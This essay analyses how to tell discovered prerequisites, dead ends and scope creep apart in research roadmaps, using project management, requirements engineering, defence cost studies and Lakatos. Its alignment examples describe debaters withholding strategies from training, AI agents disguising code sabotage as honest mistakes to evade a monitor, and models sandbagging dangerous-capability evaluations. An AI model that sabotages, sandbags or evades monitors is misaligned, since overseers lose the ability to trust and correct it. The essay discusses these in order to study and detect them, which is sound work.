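# Discovered prerequisites, dead ends and scope creep in research roadmaps

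## Research roadmaps and the three ways to read a new step

A research roadmap is a written plan that breaks a research goal into steps and shows which steps depend on which. Roadmaps for unsolved problems tend to be incomplete because their writers do not yet know how the problem divides into steps. Midway through, researchers find that they need something nobody listed, such as a proof or a way to measure what they set out to improve.

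A new step in a research roadmap can be read in three ways. The goal may have needed the step from the start, and the plan left it out. The step may be a sign that the approach cannot work. Or the goal may have grown since the work began, and the step serves the larger goal rather than the original one. A funder who is asked for another eighteen months has good reason to ask which of these is true before paying.

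AI alignment research offers many current cases. The field tries to keep AI systems from developing misaligned goals, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as goals at odds with those that the developer and the users intend. Timing matters because a safety method is of little use if it arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable systems, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up".

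### Agendas and roadmaps

Alignment researchers use the term "research agenda" loosely. In LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, an index page on a forum where many of them publish, it covers any account of the areas that a person or group works on, or thinks others should work on. Judging a new step requires a narrower definition, in which a research agenda is a stated goal together with an approach, the central idea that should make the goal reachable. One title on the LessWrong index, "scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", contains both. The goal is scalable agent alignment, and the approach is to train a model of what people want and then use that model's scores to train the AI agent. A team can drop an approach and keep the goal, for example by giving up on reward modelling but still working towards aligned agents.

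To turn an agenda into a roadmap, researchers write it out as steps and mark the dependencies between them. Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this for an approach called debate. Their goal is an AI research assistant honest enough that a company could use it internally without fear that it will sabotage the research. In debate training, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges the argument, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. The hope is that honesty turns out to be the winning strategy. A developer who relied on this would have to defend four claims:

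1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which both play their best strategies.
2. In that state, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting past a set limit.
4. The setting is forgiving enough that errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The developer needs all four claims to be true. If one wrong answer could cause a disaster, the fourth claim is false, and the argument fails even if the other three are true.

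Other parts of the same roadmap contain branches, which are different routes to the same step or goal. The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not avoiding a high-scoring strategy to stop training from reinforcing it. For example, a debater might hold back a good counterargument to keep humans from learning about it. Nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees, but Buhl and colleagues list six ideas. One is to train a separate model to predict how much reward unexplored strategies would bring. Another is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further, and see whether the frozen debater's score collapses. If either idea worked well enough alone, the developer would not need the other five.

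Failure therefore spreads through the graph in two ways. When a required step fails, everything that depends on it fails too, however much work has gone into neighbouring steps. When a branch fails, the team loses what it put into that branch and tries the next one, and the step fails only if every branch does. The distinction is a little less strict in real research. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent but flawed safety arguments might together make a decent case, so partial successes could still be of some use. Still, anyone who says "it doesn't work" should name the part of the graph that has failed.

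Steps go missing from a graph like this when the people drawing it cannot yet see all the dependencies. The institute's alignment team plans to break promising proposals into sketches of the same kind, leave the gaps visible, and fund outside specialists to fill them. One reason it gives is that the dependencies between areas of alignment research are "often hard to spot and not completely understood".

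### The critical path and the baseline

How much delay a new step causes depends on where it falls in the graph. Project managers typically judge this using the critical path. *Best Practice 6* in the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance defines it as the longest continuous sequence of activities in a schedule, which determines the earliest date the project can finish.

The guidance illustrates this with the inside of a house. Laying the floors takes 6 working days, fitting the kitchen cabinets and countertops takes 2, and setting the plumbing fixtures takes 3, for a total of 11. The laundry room cabinets take only 1 day, and the fitters can install them during the kitchen work. The laundry room therefore has one day of slack, or "float", which means it can run a day late without delaying the house. A day's delay in the kitchen makes the whole house a day late. If the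 laundry room is delayed by more than its one day of float, the critical path runs through it instead. GAO also warns against confusing critical activities with important ones. A mundane activity can be on the critical path and hold up everything else, while a delay to something that management cares about a great deal may not change the finishing date.

A newly discovered step that takes eighteen months may delay an agenda by eighteen months, by less, or not at all. The UK AI Security Institute team thinks that most of the open questions around debate do not depend on progress on the others, which would let many people work on them in parallel. Adding such a question requires more money and people, but does not necessarily delay the agenda.

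The critical path is a rougher tool in research than in house fitting. GAO cautions that even in ordinary projects the true critical path is uncertain because the durations are uncertain, and a researcher can predict how long a proof will take much less reliably than a carpet layer can predict how long a job will take. Builders also expect to do everything on their schedule, whereas a research team with six possible routes to a step may need only one of them and cannot tell beforehand which, so the length of the critical path depends on which route works.

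Identifying a step as new requires a record of the old plan. GAO's *Baseline and Current Schedules* separates the baseline, the original plan that everyone involved agreed to, from the current schedule, which managers update as the work proceeds. Comparing the two shows where the project has departed from the plan, and managers then either bring the work back into line or change the plan. For a research agenda, the baseline is the goal and the roadmap as they stood on a given date. Research groups seldom have anything as formal as a government contractor's schedule, so an outsider may have to make do with a founding paper or a grant application.

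The debate paper of May 2025 would make a serviceable baseline. It lists exploration guarantees as an unsolved problem, so if a team spends three years on them, the step is slow rather than a newly discovered prerequisite. The main argument covers only "low-stakes" settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues discuss high-stakes settings as a possible extension. If a team working from the paper later spent most of its time on those, anyone could check the paper, see that the goal had changed, and ask who decided to change it.

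### One new step under each reading

An invented agenda makes the readings easier to compare. A team wants a monitor for computer code that AI agents write, and the goal it put on paper is a monitor that flags deliberate sabotage. The approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, on examples of sabotaged and sound code. The roadmap has three steps in series, and the team has planned two years for each:

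- collect the examples;
- train the monitor on them;
- test the monitor against agents that try to get past it.

Each step needs the one before it, so every step lies on the only path through the graph. The first step finishes on time, but while sorting the examples, the team notices that it has no way to tell a deliberate flaw from an honest mistake. A classifier cannot learn a distinction that is missing from its examples, so training cannot begin until the team has a method for telling the two apart, which it estimates will take about 1.5 years to develop.

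A new step may be a **discovered prerequisite**, a step that the roadmap omitted but the original goal, pursued by this approach, required all along. On this reading, the team's only mistake was in planning. The goal included the word "deliberate" from the start, so a monitor that cannot distinguish malice from carelessness could never have met it. In software engineering, *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, by Berry, Lucena and colleagues, similarly holds that a requirement the existing scope already implies does not enlarge the scope, even if nobody wrote it down.

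The words "pursued by this approach" matter because a team that watched the agents' written reasoning instead of their code might not need this step, or might need a different one. So even a genuine prerequisite can give a team reason to change its approach if it takes enough resources. A necessary step may also be one that nobody can complete.

A new step can be read as a sign of a **dead end**, which is an approach, or one branch of it, that cannot reach the goal at an acceptable cost or in the time available. A competent saboteur would presumably write a flaw that looks exactly like a slip. If the code contains no evidence of intent, no classifier that sees only code can tell the two apart, and the step estimated at 1.5 years will never be finished. The team needs evidence about code and classifiers to test this reading, because the founding document cannot settle what the approach can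 do. Even if this approach is a dead end, the goal may well be reachable another way, since a monitor with access to the agents' reasoning might succeed.

An approach can also be a dead end because it is too slow, and alignment researchers don't know how much time they have. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, expects that plans that come to fruition after AI has begun to transform the world will often be seriously disrupted. His median date for AI of that kind is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. The invented team's original six-year plan would finish comfortably early for most of that range but too late for the near end. In a passage in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers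 used it to advance alignment. One unplanned step of 1.5 years would use up most of that extra time.

Work that finishes too late may still be useful, however. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could guide future AI systems that do alignment research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to pursue. Researchers with years invested in long projects have an obvious motive to believe this, an objection raised in the discussion of the argument. But if the argument is right, "too late" is a weaker criticism of an agenda than "impossible", because the unfinished work can still be used.

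**The scope reading.** The same step would be scope creep if the founding document had instead promised a monitor that flags dangerous flaws in code, whatever their cause. Such a monitor can work without determining whether a flaw was deliberate. Perhaps someone on the team later realised how useful it would be to know which agents to withdraw, and everyone gradually came to see the distinction as part of the project. The step still takes 1.5 years, but the original goal doesn't require it. Scope creep is work added because the goal has grown without a decision to enlarge it. To claim it is to claim that the goal has changed, and the first place to check is the baseline.

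The "without a decision" part comes from project management. *What does Scope Creep mean in Project Management?* repeats the Project Management Institute's 2008 definition of scope creep, which is adding features to a project without addressing the effects on time, costs and resources, or without the customer's approval. If the team had gone to its funder, put a price on the addition and got agreement, the project would have a new baseline and the addition would not be scope creep. The larger goal might be the better one, but the funder can fairly object to paying for it under the old description.

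### Narrowed goals and steps that fit two readings

A team that runs into an awkward new step can also narrow its goal, cutting it back so that the approach can still meet it. This is the opposite of scope creep. The monitoring team could drop the word "deliberate" and flag every dangerous flaw, or keep the word and cover only a few crude kinds of sabotage. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, may contain a real example. One strand in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering".

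Narrowing a project's goal is often sensible, but it is easy to miss from outside. The project may finish on schedule and report success, and only a comparison with the baseline shows that it succeeded at something smaller. A goal that was modest from the start does not count as narrowing. Buhl and colleagues, for example, limited their main argument to low-stakes settings in the paper that introduced it, so they had not promised anything broader before.

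A step can also be both a prerequisite and a dead end, because the two readings concern different questions. This is the worst combination for an agenda. If the monitoring team's goal requires telling sabotage from error, and code contains no trace of the difference, then the agenda needs something its approach cannot supply, and proving that the step was necessary would not save the approach.

The prerequisite and scope readings exclude each other as long as everyone uses the same baseline, because the original goal either required the step or did not. Arguments can still last a long time when people use different baselines without noticing. One researcher may be thinking of the goal in the founding document and call the step an addition, while another is thinking of the goal as the team describes it today and calls it essential. Both may be correct about the goal they have in mind.

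Scope creep can also lead to a dead end, but this does less harm than it first appears. If the monitoring team had promised only to flag dangerous flaws, and then found that nobody can infer intentions from code, it would lose the added work and whatever it had spent on it. It could then return to the original roadmap and start the second step.

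## Was the new step already implied by the original goal?

In the monitoring example, the word "deliberate" in the founding document settled whether the new step belonged to the original goal. Real documents are seldom so clear, because nobody writes down everything a goal implies. Software engineers have the same problem with customers' lists of requirements, and Berry and colleagues developed a way to distinguish late additions that the list already implied from those that go beyond it.

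### Determined and determining requirements

Their example is a calculator program. The customer has asked for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which make up the program's scope. Someone then proposes that the program check for a zero denominator before dividing. Division breaks without this check, so a customer who asked for division has in effect asked for the check too. Someone else proposes exponentiation. The four operations work without it, and adding it would make a different calculator from the one the customer asked for.

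Berry and colleagues call the zero check a scope-determined (D) requirement and exponentiation a scope-determining (G) requirement. The letters come from the ends of the two words. Formally, let *C* be a system and let *R* be its scope, meaning a set of requirements for *C*. A candidate requirement *r* is:

- **scope-determined** if at least one other requirement in *R* needs *r* in order to function correctly in *C*;
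- **scope-determining** if no requirement in *R* needs *r* in order to function correctly in *C*.

A requirement can change category when the scope changes. A check that stops users from raising zero to a negative power is scope-determined for a calculator with exponentiation, but unnecessary for the four-function calculator.

One determined requirement often brings others with it. The zero check, for instance, needs something to show the user when it fails. Berry and colleagues therefore define the completion of a scope as the scope with all its determined requirements made explicit, including those that follow from other determined requirements. They suggest finding it in rounds:

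1. Choose a scope.
2. Ask what each requirement in it implies, alone and in combination with the others. Engineers have standard techniques for this, such as fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a possible failure to its causes.
3. Add any determined requirements to the scope, and put any determining ones on a backlog list for a later version.
4. Repeat with the longer list until a round produces nothing new.

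If the customer decides to bring in something from the backlog, the scope has changed and the process starts again. Berry and colleagues don't claim that the process will find everything, since the analysts still need skill and luck. They leave to future work whether the order in which analysts consider requirements affects the result.

### Two definitions of scope creep

For Berry and colleagues, only a determining requirement such as exponentiation can be true scope creep, because the zero check was already in the scope. The Project Management Institute's definition depends instead on whether the team had permission for the addition. In *Top five causes of scope creep ... and what to do about them*, a paper for one of the institute's conferences, Larson and Larson (2009) warn that requirements a team discovers along the way can often become creep.

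If a programmer quietly adds the zero check, that is creep under the institute's definition, because nobody approved the work, but not under Berry and colleagues'. The two definitions also seem to differ on exponentiation that the customer has approved, although Berry and colleagues' procedure treats such a decision as the start of a new scope.

It is simplest to separate whether a step is needed from whether the team has permission to do it. A research team that spends a year on a genuine prerequisite without telling its funder has failed to report something important, but its goal has not grown. The funder may still be reasonably annoyed, because the work has to be paid for.

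In an example from Larson and Larson, a company is installing software to calculate sales commissions. A developer who is ahead of schedule offers to connect it to the company's accounts, which would save the accounts staff many hours. The connection takes longer than he expects, and he never finishes testing the exceptions in the commission system. The software goes live on time with some of those exceptions broken. In Berry and colleagues' terms, the accounts connection was a determining requirement, and it took time away from the exceptions, which were determined requirements.

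### The evidence from software projects

Berry and colleagues support their distinction with projects that Berry had studied earlier or whose authors worked with him. The successful one is Lihua Ou's master's project, a picture-drawing program that she specified by writing its user manual first. She planned ten months of work, including two for the requirements. Berry, who was both her supervisor and her customer, made her revise the manual whenever he disliked something or could not fully understand it. The manual took 4.9 months and went through eleven versions before she began the design.

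Ou thought she would finish at least three months late. But design, programming and testing took 4.1 months instead of the seven she had allowed, and she finished on time. The few corrections that came up during programming delayed her by only hours. Berry and colleagues now interpret the revisions after the first version as a search for determined requirements, because those revisions dealt with exceptions to, and variations of, things already in the manual.

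Berry and his co-researchers interviewed staff at a firm they call Company X, where managers ended the requirements work on its scheduled date, finished or not. Programmers filled the gaps with their own guesses. Their colleagues resented each of these changes as "requirements creep", so the programmers stopped reporting them, and the written specification no longer matched the code. The researchers concluded that almost all the supposed creep had been in somebody's mind from the beginning. Calling it creep had made matters worse by giving people a reason to hide necessary work.

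Another firm set out to copy a product exactly and gave its developers a one-sentence specification, "Mimic this Webpage." They delivered six months late, and within three months testers had logged 681 defects. Daniel Isaacs, an employee who was writing his master's thesis on the project, attributed 37 of the first 100 to missing requirements and 63 to programming mistakes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Berry and colleagues were rereading their own case studies. They rightly point out that nobody could have slanted the original data towards an idea that did not yet exist, but they sorted the requirements into categories themselves, afterwards. Isaacs's case hardly tests the idea, because when the goal is an exact copy, every missing behaviour is a determined requirement by definition.

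Ou's project has a different problem. Her customer had already learned from several prototypes what he wanted, and there was no comparable project in which programming started after two months. Berry and colleagues list the claim that missing determined requirements raise costs and lower quality as a hypothesis for future research. The distinction is still usable without that claim, but these projects don't prove how much time it saves.

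### What changes when the system does not exist yet

Berry and colleagues ask what a requirement needs to function correctly in *C*, which assumes that *C* exists or that there is at least a fairly clear idea of it. For example, an engineer who asks what division requires already knows what a calculator does. But researchers working on an unsolved problem have a goal and a central idea, and whether a step is necessary may depend on which of the two they hold fixed.

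In debate, for example, developers need exploration guarantees because they rely on training to make the debaters honest. A safety method that instead restricted what an AI system can do, whether or not it was honest, might not need them. The guarantees are therefore a requirement of debate, but not necessarily of the goal of safe AI research assistance.

A step that the chosen approach needs but some others don't still counts as a prerequisite, though a team may be able to avoid it by changing approach. If every known approach to the goal needs the step, changing approach will not avoid the work.

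Claims of necessity are also less certain in research than in calculator design. A mathematician who says that a proof needs a certain lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one) often means that she can't see how to do without it, and someone else may later find a way. Researchers who say a step was "required all along" are therefore judging from what they know now, and they may have to withdraw the claim.

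Vague goals cause a worse problem because they make scope creep both more likely and harder to detect. Larson and Larson call unclear scope a "breeding ground" for creep. If the goal is to "make AI safe", achieving it involves most of alignment research, a good deal of law and probably the physical security of data centres, so nothing the team adds would count as creep.

A short goal can still be specific. "Mimic this Webpage" is as short as "make AI safe", and it was a poor way to brief programmers, but anyone unsure whether a feature belonged could check the page. A research goal needs a similar reference, such as a stated measure of success or an example of a result that would meet the goal.

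### Checking a step against a dated baseline

With the baseline in hand, a reviewer can ask four questions:

1. What exactly did the team promise, and when?
2. If the team skipped the new step, could it still deliver what it promised? If so, the step is an addition.
3. If not, would a team with a different approach to the same goal need the step too?
4. If the step is an addition, did anyone with the authority to enlarge the goal decide to do so?

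The date of the goal statement matters because teams revise their goals. Some interpretability researchers have revised their aims, for instance, and a reviewer who starts from the revised version will think the newer work was always part of the plan. US defence officials guard against this in weapons programmes. McNicol (2022) explains in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)* that they update a programme's baseline as it proceeds but still measure cost growth from the original one.

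Suppose that in March 2025 a team won a grant to build "a test that detects when a language model deliberately underperforms on evaluations of dangerous capabilities". Researchers call this behaviour sandbagging. A model that hid its ability to break into computers, for example, could pass as harmless. The team trains the model briefly on correct answers and measures how far its score rises, on the theory that a model that was holding back will improve unusually fast. A year later, the team asks for money for three more pieces of work.

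A team that tests for sandbagging by training the model further first needs a way to distinguish an ability the model was hiding from one it has just learned. Without this, the test would wrongly flag honest models that learn quickly, and the team could not deliver what it promised. A team that looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, without further training, would not have this problem. The step is therefore a prerequisite of the approach, though it may not be possible to draw the distinction reliably.

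The team also wants a collection of models trained to deliberately underperform. It needs known cases to check whether its test detects anything. A team taking almost any other approach would need them too, so the collection is a prerequisite of the goal, or very close to one.

The last request is for a method that stops models from sandbagging. It may be the most valuable of the three, but the team promised only to detect sandbagging, which doesn't require preventing it. If the funder has agreed to a larger goal, the project has a new baseline. If the team started the work without that agreement, this is scope creep. If work has not begun, the idea belongs on the backlog until someone decides whether to pursue it.

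The answers depend heavily on the wording of the goal. If the team had promised "trustworthy evaluations", it could have defended all three requests as prerequisites. When the original wording supports two readings equally well, the reviewer should admit that the baseline does not settle the matter. The team and the funder can still agree on a clearer goal and judge later additions against it.

### What weapons programmes show about changing goals

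Weapons programmes have the dated baselines that research projects often lack, so analysts can try to work out how much of an overrun came from a bad plan and how much from later decisions. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, from the US research institute RAND, defines cost growth as the ratio of a programme's final cost estimate to its baseline estimate. RAND's 2008 study *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* examines 35 mature programmes and divides the causes of their cost growth into errors in estimation and scheduling, government decisions, financial matters and miscellaneous items.

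Decisions caused more than two-thirds of the cost growth, on a simple average across the programmes. Changes in the quantity ordered accounted for 22 percent, growth in requirements for 13 percent and schedule changes for 9 percent. Errors in cost estimation accounted for 10 percent. These figures are probably percentages of the original cost estimate rather than shares of the overrun, because the three kinds of decision add up to only 44 percent, yet they make up most of the decisions category, which is supposed to exceed two-thirds.

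RAND's categories do not match Berry and colleagues', so its figures do not show that projects overrun mainly because people enlarge their goals. Of the three kinds of decision, only growth in requirements clearly means that the weapon has to do more. Buying more aircraft, or building them more slowly, doesn't necessarily change what each aircraft must do. The closer comparison is between 13 percent for requirements and 10 percent for estimating errors, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures. Even that comparison is rough, since an estimating error may be a missing step or just an optimistic guess about prices. Growth in requirements that the government approved also would not count as scope creep under the Project Management Institute's definition.

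The large share attributed to quantity changes may also be misleading. A presentation from NDIA (2014), a defence industry association, covered six programmes that had all changed the quantity ordered. The change typically resulted from another problem. For example, if a weapon turns out to cost more than planned, the government may buy fewer, which raises the cost of each one further. An analyst could record the cut in quantity and miss the bad cost estimate that led to it.

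McNicol attributes the growth differently, separating unrealistic baselines from programme changes, which he defines as changes in capability made for reasons other than problems with the programme. For programmes approved when budgets were tight, unpublished Pentagon data imply that unrealistic baselines caused about 55 percent of the growth and programme changes a little over a third. His own statistical model, fitted to 156 completed programmes, gives a share of just under a third for unrealistic baselines. He counts cost growth as a baseline error if the original requirements were loosely stated and the planned weapon was unlikely to meet them as the military understood them, though another analyst might well attribute that growth to a new requirement.

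He suspects that competition for money causes many of the unrealistic baselines. Programmes approved in two periods of tight budgets exceeded their planned unit costs by an average of 46 and 37 percent, compared with 18 and 2 percent for those approved in the more generous periods that followed. Research teams also compete for grants, so a dated proposal may record the goal accurately but be unreliable about the work required.

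None of these shares can serve as a base rate for research agendas. *Why System Costs Go Sky High* (2008), a press account of the RAND study, reports that technical challenges caused less than 4 percent of the problem, though it treats RAND's percentages as shares of cases. Even if the figure is right, it comes from programmes that normally set their baselines after one to four years of technology development, by the end of which engineers should have demonstrated prototypes of the critical technologies. Many missing prerequisites will therefore have been found before the baseline is set. An alignment roadmap is usually written before that stage, so missed steps probably account for more of its later growth.

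The practice of keeping separate accounts carries over to research better than the numbers do. *Complexity in an Unexpected Place*, a 2020 article in the Defense Acquisition Research Journal, proposes that weapons programmes report the cost of meeting original requirements separately from the cost of new ones. It also warns that managers are unlikely to do this accurately, because they have strong incentives to blame new requirements and are often confused about what the baseline contained. Research teams may instead be tempted to tell a funder that a new step was necessary all along, because they often enlarge their own goals and then have no one else to blame for the change.

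## Can the approach still reach the goal?

The baseline shows whether the monitoring team needs a way to tell sabotage from honest mistakes. To judge whether it can develop one, the team needs evidence about the approach itself.

Four kinds of evidence suggest that a required step is out of reach. The strongest is a proof that the step is impossible. The next strongest is a finding that completing the step would also solve the original problem, which would make the rest of the approach unnecessary. Two weaker kinds are a series of repairs that each lead only to another repair, and a series of good attempts that all fail for the same reason.

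### Proofs that rule the step out

Suppose the monitoring team tests its classifier on equal numbers of sabotaged and honestly flawed programs, and the classifier sees only the code. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the two groups, which measures how different they look. It is the largest difference, over all sets of programs, between the probability that a sabotaged program falls in the set and the probability that an honestly flawed one does.

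On average, a classifier can then be right at most (1 + *d*)/2 of the time. If saboteurs imitate honest mistakes perfectly, *d* is 0 and the best classifier does no better than a coin toss. If their imitation is slightly imperfect and *d* is 0.1, the best classifier is right 55 percent of the time.

A result like this is a lower bound, a minimum amount of error or effort that no method of a given type can avoid. It is strong evidence because it covers methods nobody has thought of yet. If *d* is 0, the team would still be guessing after collecting more examples or training a larger model.

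However, the bound holds only under its assumptions, which people tend to forget even when they remember the conclusion. This one assumes that the classifier sees only code, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that can also read the agents' reasoning. Similarly, no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, but putting two marks on the ruler makes it possible.

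Many bounds also describe the worst case, and real agents may be less skilled at sabotage than the proof assumes. A safety team should be more cautious than most about relying on this, because it is partly guarding against agents that look for the worst case.

A proof may also rule out only a provisional version of the idea. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) gives the example of Newton, who first worked out his theory of gravity for a single planet circling a fixed sun. His third law of motion forbids this, since the planet must also pull on the sun. Newton revised the model so that both bodies revolved around their common centre of gravity, and continued developing the theory.

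The best answer to an impossibility proof is to identify one of its assumptions that the approach doesn't need, then show that the approach works without it. Some of the dispute over AI debate concerns such an assumption, about how much computation an honest debater needs. If the only assumption a team could drop is its own central idea, the approach is a dead end, and reaching the goal requires a different approach.

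### Steps that contain the original problem

The monitoring team might plan to label its examples with a second program that detects whether a flaw in any piece of code was deliberate. If that program worked even on code from agents trying to fool it, the team could use it as the monitor and would not need the classifier.

A team can check whether an approach has only renamed the original problem by asking how much of the remaining roadmap would still be necessary if the new step were solved. If the answer is none, the goal may still be reachable, but the team has no more reason to expect success than it had before it adopted the approach.

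The check can go wrong because the last step of a successful approach may look much the same. Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians failed to prove for more than 300 years, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Rognes (2016), in *Fermat, Taniyama-Shimura-Weil and Andrew Wiles, Part I*, sketches the route that finally worked:

1. In 1984, Gerhard Frey used a supposed solution to Fermat's equation to write down an elliptic curve, which is a certain kind of cubic equation.
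2. In 1986, Kenneth Ribet showed that this curve could not come from a modular form, a type of highly symmetrical function.
3. In 1994, Andrew Wiles proved that a large class of elliptic curves, including any that Frey's construction could produce, do come from modular forms. Frey's curve therefore cannot exist, and neither can the solution.

After 1986, all the remaining difficulty lay in the third step, which covered far more than Fermat's equation. Frey and Ribet's work had still contributed something, because without it a proof of the third step would not have proved Fermat's theorem. It had also moved the problem to a part of mathematics with better tools, although a pessimist could have said that the new problem was harder. *The Way to the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2009) points out that the methods that solved the problem did not come from "classical" number theory.

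A team accused of going in a circle should explain why the new step is easier than the original problem. The monitoring team has a decent explanation. It needs labels only for its training examples, and it could pay engineers to plant some of the flaws, so it would know which ones were deliberate. A classifier trained on human sabotage might miss sabotage by an AI agent, but that is a different and perhaps smaller problem.

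### Repairs that lead only to more repairs

Suppose the monitor misses an act of sabotage that looks like a typing error. The team adds typing errors to the monitor's training examples, and it catches the next sabotage of that kind. Then it misses a flaw that looks like the result of misreading a manual, so the team adds those too. After two years, every repair has worked, but nobody can tell whether the monitor is any closer to the goal.

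Lakatos developed a way of judging sequences like this for scientific theories. He thought it a mistake to judge a theory alone, since every theory faces some contrary evidence from the day someone proposes it. He looked instead at how a series of theories changes as scientists respond to that evidence. A theory's empirical content, in his terms, is the range of observable events that it forbids. The series is:

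- **theoretically progressive** if each new theory has more content than the one before it;
- **empirically progressive** if some of the additional predictions also turn out to be correct, so that scientists learn new facts;
- **degenerating** if it is not progressive, for instance because each change only explains away the latest failure.

His main example is an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. Newtonian astronomers keep the theory and propose that a small unknown planet is pulling on the first one. They calculate its orbit and build a larger telescope to look for it. If they can't find it, they propose that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and send a satellite to check. If the satellite finds no cloud, they may question the theory behind its instruments.

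Lakatos calls what the astronomers refuse to give up, here Newton's laws, the hard core of a research programme. The assumptions they are willing to change form its protective belt. He considers their behaviour reasonable because every excuse is also a testable prediction. These predictions need to succeed only "intermittently", but some must succeed. If the astronomers never found a planet, a cloud or a fault in the instruments, the series would have gained testable predictions without producing a single new fact.

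In a later essay in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos distinguishes three sorts of ad hoc repair. The first adds no new predictions. The second adds predictions, but none of them has come true. The third makes predictions that do come true, but it has no connection with the programme's central idea. Engineers may be happy with the third sort because it works, but it is poor evidence for the approach because its success didn't come from that central idea.

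The monitoring team could apply this by having outsiders write twenty new kinds of disguised sabotage after every repair. If the monitor misses 14 of the first twenty, 9 of the second and 5 of the third, the repairs are also helping it catch kinds of sabotage they weren't designed for. If it misses 14, 14 and 15, each repair is probably fixing only the failures it was made for. However, the outsiders may be getting better at disguising sabotage, in which case a steady number of misses would mean the monitor had improved.

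A long pause between successes is also only weak evidence of degeneration. According to Lakatos, the mathematics Newton needed to replace point-like planets with solid spheres was so difficult that it delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. A review of his work halfway through would have found him stuck on that step.

Lakatos was judging science, where any new fact counts as progress, so his standard is in one respect too generous for an agenda with a fixed goal. A team funded to build a monitor can publish interesting discoveries about code for years, and so be progressive by his measure, without getting any closer to detecting sabotage.

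### Good attempts that fail for one reason

When several capable teams try a step and each fails for a different reason, the step may just be hard, and a better attempt might succeed. If they all fail for the same reason, there is probably an obstacle that more attempts of that sort won't overcome. The attempts have to be good and should use different methods, because five failures from one laboratory may only reflect problems with how that laboratory works.

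Lakatos describes a case from chemistry that lasted about a century. In 1815, William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many measured weights did not fit, including chlorine's, which was about 35.5. Prout replied that the samples were impure. His followers improved one purification technique after another, but chlorine stayed at about 35.5. In 1860, after years of careful measurement, the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation.

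All the attempts relied on the unstated assumption that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that this is false. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37, that behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Physical methods can separate them, and their weights are very close to whole numbers. Prout had therefore been roughly right, but chemical purification could not have shown it.

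A shared reason for failure can be good evidence against a method but poor evidence against the goal. In 1871 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued that there could not be two kinds of hydrogen, because if some molecules were heavier than others, people would be able to separate them, and no one could. His argument relied on what laboratories could do at the time, although it looked like a proof of impossibility.

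The natural response to several similar failures is to find the assumption they share and make one serious attempt without it. If that attempt fails in the same way, there is much stronger evidence that the approach is a dead end.

Lakatos concludes that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme. That seems too generous, because by his own account the solution was a by-product of research in a distant field, and Prout's followers did not think of trying physical separation. A funder would have been right to stop paying for chemical purification in 1860, even if they did so because they wrongly rejected Prout's theory of atomic weights.

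### How long to wait

Judging a programme over time requires somebody to decide when enough time has passed. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, raised this objection in *Consolations for the Specialist*. He argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because a series of theories that appears to be degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance. But whatever the limit, one can ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Setting a limit therefore exposes the standard to much the same criticism that Lakatos had made of people who reject theories at the first contrary result, but nobody ever has to stop if there is no limit.

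Lakatos conceded that it is very difficult to decide when a research programme has degenerated hopelessly, that a programme far behind its rivals may still recover, and that people can be wise only after the event. But he insisted that the scores of rival programmes be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

Lakatos died in 1974 without writing the full reply to Feyerabend that he had planned. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini reconstructs their argument as an imaginary dialogue, paraphrasing the two men's papers and letters. In that dialogue, Lakatos allows a scientist to stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided the scientist admits its poor record. But he thinks journals should refuse to publish the work and foundations to fund it. He also accepts that past performance is a guide to the future only if one assumes, without proof, that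 successful programmes are more likely to keep succeeding. On that assumption, most of the resources should go to the progressing rival, but not all.

In the dialogue, Feyerabend answers that a rule requiring only honesty would let a thief steal as much as he liked, as long as he admitted it. Lakatos adds a penalty by asking foundations to withhold money, but he is then using institutions to bring back the stopping rule that he couldn't justify by argument.

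Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's definitions don't set a date for abandoning an approach. A funder with a limited budget can manage without one, because it only has to decide which of the available approaches deserves the next grant. Many alignment projects also have a deadline that is uncertain but not arbitrary in the way Feyerabend meant, because their results have to arrive before the systems they are meant for.

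Comparing approaches helps less when the current one has no rival. Lakatos held that scientists should not discard a theory until they have accepted a better one. A funder who followed this rule would keep paying for a failing approach until someone had a better idea. The funder could instead pay people to look for one.

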